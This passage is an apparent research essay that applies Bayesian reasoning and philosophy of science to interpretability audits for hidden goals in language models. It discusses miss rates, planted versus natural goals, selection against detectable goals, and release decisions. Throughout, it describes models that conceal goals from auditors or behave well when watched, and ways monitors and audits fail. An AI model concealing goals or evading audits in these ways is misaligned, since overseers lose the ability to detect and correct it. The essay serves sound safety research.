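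To get this result, the researchers froze the first 12 layers of the network so that the features they were measuring could not change. Developers don't normally do that, so in an ordinary training run the network may come to represent the same concept in a different direction. Price's full equation has a second term for this kind of change, which covers traits that change between one generation and the next. A probe that worked at the start of training may then fail later without any sign of trouble, just as the delay in OPERA's optical fibre changed after physicists had measured it correctly.

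T and A may also depend on each other. If developers reject or retrain every model in which a tool detects a bad goal, they select for models whose bad goals the tool misses. Suppose a tool finds 90 percent of planted goals but only half of the goals that have survived such selection. A search that finds nothing should then only halve the odds of a hidden goal, but someone relying on the result for planted goals would cut them to about a tenth.

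## What each account advises when the two conflict

Suppose a selection argument gives a 30 percent chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and an audit of the model's internals then finds none. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real model. Let T be the claim that the model has a hidden goal, A the assumption that the audit would find such a goal, and E the clean audit. T and A together imply that the audit will find a hidden goal, so given E, at least one of them is false.

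### How much a clean audit should reassure

Astronomers could keep Newton's theory when the Moon seemed to speed up because hardly any rival explained the acceleration. T lacks this protection because the alternative is that the model has no hidden goal, in which case we should expect a clean audit. The rivals' share, r, is therefore close to 1, as in an experiment designed to decide between two theories.

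Dorling described a similar case in psychoanalysis. Freud inferred from a patient's dream that the patient had witnessed a particular scene as a small child, but the parents denied it had happened. A defender of Freud could say that the parents had repressed the memory. Dorling thought this reply was inadequate, because people who reject Freud's theory would expect the denial anyway. The reply that a model must have concealed its goal from the auditors has the same weakness.

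How far T falls depends on how often the audit misses hidden goals. Of 1,000 models like this one, 300 would have a hidden goal. If the audit misses 20 percent of such goals and never raises a false alarm, 60 of the 300 pass, along with all 700 of the others. So 60 of the 760 models that pass have a hidden goal, or about 8 percent. In general, with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

new odds of a hidden goal = old odds × m ÷ (1 − f)

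| Miss rate, m | 30 percent falls to, if f is 0 | 30 percent falls to, if f is 0.1 | Starting probability that would end at 50 percent, if f is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 9% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 28% | 56% |

The last column shows how strong a selection argument must be to outweigh the audit. If the audit misses only a fifth of hidden goals, someone must be more than 83 percent sure of a hidden goal beforehand to still think one more likely than not afterward. Strevens's and Dorling's formulas agree when r is 1, so their dispute doesn't affect the 8 percent result here.

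The clean audit rules out only the goals that the tool would have found. With m at 0.2, the chance that the model has a goal the tool would miss was 6 percent before the audit. It rises to 8 percent when the model passes, and that 8 percent is all the remaining risk.

### The miss rate for goals nobody planted

In this calculation, m is the miss rate for models that have a hidden goal of the kind the selection argument predicts. Researchers can measure a miss rate only for goals they have planted, and the two rates may be very different.

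For example, Anthropic describes how researchers made the test models in *AuditBench* (2026) from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They first taught it a hidden behaviour, then trained it not to confess, because a model that admits its goal when asked would be too easy to catch. Retraining every model that fails an audit would favour goals that a tool for reading activations misses, but training a model not to confess doesn't.

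Suppose auditors miss 10 percent of planted goals, a quarter of the goals that arise in ordinary training are equally easy to find, and auditors miss 70 percent of the rest. Then m is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.7, or 0.55. A clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden goal to 19 percent, but using the rate for planted goals would give 4 percent.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this difficulty "transportability", a term from statistics for whether a causal relationship found in one setting holds in another. A change to a model's activations may make the model more honest on one set of prompts but have no effect on other prompts or in another model. According to the paper, statisticians have worked out when such conclusions carry over, but interpretability researchers have largely not adopted their methods. To apply a miss rate measured on planted goals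 to natural ones, auditors need a reason to think the two kinds of goal are similar in whatever way the tool depends on.

If an audit finds X failures and detects a fraction p of all failures, the true number is about X ÷ p. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a correction of this kind and points out that, if p is unknown, the audit gives only an upper limit on how well aligned a system is. In its toy model, if detection gets worse at a certain rate as systems grow, the audited figure stays roughly constant while true alignment falls towards zero. When an audit finds no failures, the correction doesn't help even if p is known, because X ÷ p is also 0. Developers then need a prior probability from another source, such as the selection argument.

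A defender of T could instead claim that training produces only goals no tool can find. Then m is 1, and the clean audit leaves the probability unchanged. But this version of T predicts nothing about audits, so no audit could support it either. It also claims more than the original, so the argument for giving the original a probability of 30 percent may not justify one that high for this version.

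### An alarm that the theory did not expect

Suppose instead that the developers' selection argument makes them 70 percent confident that the model has no hidden goal, but the audit reports one. If the audit detects 80 percent of hidden goals and its false-alarm rate f is 0.1, then out of 1,000 such models it would flag 240 of the 300 with a hidden goal and 70 of the 700 without one. The probability of a hidden goal rises from 30 percent to 240/310, or 77 percent. If f is 0.4, there are 280 false alarms, and the probability rises only to 46 percent.

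A stronger argument could outweigh the alarm. If the argument left only a 1 percent chance of a hidden goal, the alarm would raise that chance to just about 7 percent, even with f at 0.1.

An audit can easily have a high false-alarm rate without anyone noticing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had tested thousands of points without allowing for chance. An auditor who checks 10,000 features, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking suspicious by accident, has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With f that high, an alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal only from 30 to 35 percent. Statisticians can correct for many comparisons, but the paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, which is that a record of a network's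 computations usually fits more than one explanation.

An auditor who believes the alarm may also have to convince other people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that findings about a model's internals will probably persuade others only if they rest partly on behaviour. For instance, if a tool shows malign reasoning, that reasoning should help predict what the model does. Requiring this would also lower f, because a false reading will seldom predict behaviour correctly. But a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might never supply such evidence, so its absence doesn't prove that the alarm was false.

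### The assumptions on each side

Duhem's argument implies that "the theory" and "the tool" are each a group of assumptions, and that the conflict doesn't show which one failed. The most obvious suspects are these:

| The selection argument assumes that | The audit assumes that |
|---|---|
| The model has definite goals and not just many separate habits | The tool can represent a goal in the form in which the network stores it |
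| Training rewarded the hidden goal at least as well as the intended one | The auditors searched for the right concept |
| The network had some beginnings of the goal for training to strengthen | The goal was active on the prompts they used |
| Later training did not remove the goal | The software worked and nobody misread its output |

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give a fuller list of the assumptions behind the tools. They borrow a rule from economics, where researchers who make a causal claim must state the assumptions under which their data would show it. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder, for instance, must assume that it recovers the network's own features and not an arbitrary alternative set, that each feature stands for a single concept, and that no feature that matters is missing. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another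 to see what changes. They must assume that this does not activate parts of the network that were otherwise inactive.

Different assumptions matter in the two conflicts. A clean audit relies most on the assumption that no relevant feature is missing. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Patrick Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. An alarm relies more on the assumption that the suspicious feature means what its label implies and drives the behaviour. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues altered what seemed to be the right direction in a network's activations, and its behaviour changed as expected, but a different direction produced the same change.

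Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers, mostly well-known ones, and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions. Two people then checked the titles and abstracts of 30 papers with the same result, though they often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The samples are small, and an abstract is an unlikely place for a list of assumptions. The result shows a habit of leaving assumptions unstated, but it doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong.

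Quine's wider point, that different sets of beliefs can fit the same observations, also applies to networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two research groups whose explanations of how the same network performs a task both seemed correct but relied on contradictory mechanisms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports similar ambiguity in very small networks. It acknowledges that this may not carry over to large ones, but argues that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear should show why.

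Experiments can break some of these ties. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who removed particular kinds of linguistic information from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse it predicted words. They found that how easily a probe could detect a property did not predict how much BERT relied on it. An auditor can run the same experiment on a goal they suspect a model has.

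Quine's maxim of minimum mutilation is less useful. It protects beliefs that many others depend on, such as Newton's theory in 1846. Few beliefs depend on the theory that training produces hidden goals or the theory that autoencoders find a network's own concepts, so the maxim protects neither.

Background assumptions also affect whether a finding counts as an anomaly. Researchers who enlarge an autoencoder often find that one feature splits into several narrower ones. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this is a problem only for someone who assumes that a network has a single correct set of parts. Biologists choose whether to study cells, organs or whole animals according to what they want to explain, without asking which is the true level. If Williams and colleagues are right, a set of features that works well for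 steering a model's writing may still be the wrong one for finding a hidden goal.

### Checks that would justify the numbers

Franklin's strategies show how auditors could measure m instead of guessing it. One team could plant goals in some copies of the audited model and leave other copies alone. A second team should then audit all the copies without knowing which are which, so that the same trial measures both m and f. The first team should also plant goals by several methods. If the miss rate varies greatly between methods, auditors should not expect it to hold for goals that arose naturally.

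The audit also needs many trials. If the auditors find all 14 planted goals, that result would still occur about one time in twenty with an audit that misses 19 percent of goals. To rule out a miss rate of 5 percent with the same confidence, the auditors would have to find all 59 of 59 planted goals.

Auditors also need to know that the equipment worked. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes seven errors in software for checking the validity of AI benchmarks. Six had gone unnoticed in old code, and the researchers introduced the seventh while repairing another. The software produced plausible numbers, and nobody could tell from them whether the audit had found no problem or had looked at the wrong thing. Auditors could catch many such errors by testing for a known signal, for example by checking on the day of the audit that the tool still finds a concept the model certainly uses.

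To estimate f, auditors need controls with nothing to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, criticizes researchers for often reporting results on carefully selected examples and leaving out simple comparisons such as random activations. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) recommends using several kinds of control and reporting results separately for each. A test may correctly reject a random direction in the activations but accept an equally meaningless one that preserves the structure of the data. A single average across controls would hide this weakness.

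Repeating an audit helps only if the repetitions can fail independently. Three independent audits that each miss 20 percent of hidden goals would all miss the same goal only 0.8 percent of the time, and three clean results would lower a 30 percent probability of a hidden goal to about 0.3 percent. But if 15 percent of hidden goals are invisible to every tool of this kind, and the other misses are due to chance, each audit still misses 20 percent while all three miss just over 15 percent. Three clean results then leave a 6 percent probability of a hidden goal, hardly better than the 8 percent after one, and further audits would not lower it noticeably, however many were run.

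Handing audits to AI systems could make shared flaws more common. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither the AI agents nor their human supervisors notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. If a thousand agents all missed the same problem, their agreement that nothing was wrong would look very convincing. A different kind of evidence, such as a search of the training data or a test of behaviour, would add more than another run of the same tool.

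Mayo would use these error rates but not the 30 percent. On her account, a clean audit supports the claim that the model has no hidden goal only if the audit would very probably have found one had one existed, so an audit with m at 0.6 supports it very little. The selection argument would have to meet the same standard. Counting possible goals is not a test that the argument could have failed, so she would not accept the resulting 30 percent as evidence.

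Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply Mayo's idea to language models. They doubt that probes can establish what a model believes, because probes don't rule out rival explanations. A model might represent a statement as true, or merely accept it for the task at hand, as a lawyer accepts a client's story. Either would guide the model's answers, and a probe would probably detect both. The difference shows when circumstances change, since acceptance varies with what is at stake and belief should not. Friedman and Duede therefore want severe tests of behaviour across many kinds of conversation, and they acknowledge that a conclusion holds only for the kinds tested.

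They are right that a probe alone seldom excludes such rivals. But behaviour alone also seldom settles whether a model has a hidden goal, because a model that conceals its aims acts like one that has none, at least while it thinks someone is watching. Tests that combine probes with behaviour would be more severe than either alone. For example, auditors could vary the stakes and check whether the internal signal and the behaviour change together.

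*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) puts a similar demand in statistical form. One failure proves that a system can fail, but passing a chosen set of tests doesn't rule failure out. The paper therefore tests two null hypotheses, one that the system has no failures and the other that this auditor's strategy will eventually find one. Evidence against the second is more informative than an audit that stopped without finding anything, but unless the strategy would have found any failure that existed, it doesn't show that the system is sound.

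### What the excuses predict

Lakatos would let the defenders of T blame the tool, provided their excuse predicts something new. "The tool missed the goal" predicts nothing, whereas "the goal is active only when the model believes nobody is testing it" predicts that the tool will find the goal on prompts that look like real use. If auditors try such prompts and still find nothing, the defenders can no longer use that excuse and should record the failure.

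"The goal is stored differently" can also be a good repair, as work on the board game Othello shows. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves, then searched its activations for a representation of the board. Simple probes for black and white pieces did badly. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that the model instead records whether a piece belongs to the player about to move. Simple probes for "mine" and "yours" worked very well, and changing the activations along those directions altered the model's moves as predicted. Friedman and Duede take the episode as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a network. It also shows that people who blamed the search were right, and they could demonstrate this because they had specified the alternative representation.

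Defenders of the tool should face the same demand. Suppose they explain a false alarm by saying that the suspicious feature responds to fiction about deception. That explanation predicts that the feature will be active on crime novels, and that a better tool will separate deception from fiction about it. If they only relabel the feature after each mistake, their programme is degenerating. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a testable claim of this kind requires researchers to identify a stable part of the network, predict what will happen when they change it, and decide in advance what would count as failure.

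Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Lakatos to distinguish an explanation's fit to existing data from its success on new data, much as engineers test a network on examples it did not see in training. They suspect that sparse autoencoders are partly ad hoc, because researchers can freely vary some features that have little effect on the network's output, and often add more features without a clear justification.

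They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and give it a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log(probability of the data, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

If we measure a repair's length and its improvement in fit in bits, a repair that takes 10 extra bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times as probable. This penalises elaborate repairs, but a repair that fits old data well can pass without predicting anything, so a separate test on new data is still necessary. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) similarly connects ad hoc rescues with overfitting, in which a model matches the quirks of its training data and then fails on new cases.

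A team could also test its own standards for accepting repairs. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* suggests submitting a vacuous repair, one that changes nothing of substance, to see whether it passes the usual checks. The paper did not run this control. If a vacuous repair passes, then passing the same checks is little evidence for a repair such as "the goal is stored differently."

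### What to believe and what to do

These accounts mostly concern what to believe about the model. Developers also have to decide whether to release it, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* treats whether a model is scheming as a classification problem with two possible errors: releasing a model that is scheming, and being unable to release one that isn't.

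Suppose that releasing a model with a hidden goal does 100 units of harm on average, that monitoring causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents half the harm, and that holding the model back causes a loss of 20. The expected loss from an unmonitored release is then 100 times the probability of a hidden goal. These figures, like the probabilities, are illustrative.

| Result | Probability of a hidden goal | Cost of release without monitoring | Cost of release with monitoring | Cost of holding back |
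|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audit, m = 0.2 | 8% | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Clean audit, m = 0.8 | 26% | 26 | 14 | 20 |
| Alarm, f = 0.4 | 46% | 46 | 24 | 20 |
| Alarm, f = 0.1 | 77% | 77 | 40 | 20 |

After a clean audit, release with monitoring has the lowest expected loss whether m is 0.2 or 0.8, so the developers don't have to settle how good the tool is before they act. After an alarm, holding back has the lowest expected loss at either value of f, so they can reasonably act on the alarm even if f is 0.4 and the model probably has no hidden goal.

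The miss rate, m, would matter to developers who wanted to save money by not monitoring. With these costs, the probability of a hidden goal would have to be below 2 percent, which requires m to be below about 5 percent. That is a demanding standard for planted goals, and nobody yet knows how to show that a tool meets it for natural ones.

These decisions would change if the possible losses were different, even if the probabilities stayed the same. A company bears much of the loss from a delay, while the harm from a hidden goal may fall mostly on other people. The company and a regulator could therefore agree that the chance of a hidden goal is 8 percent and still disagree about whether to release the model.
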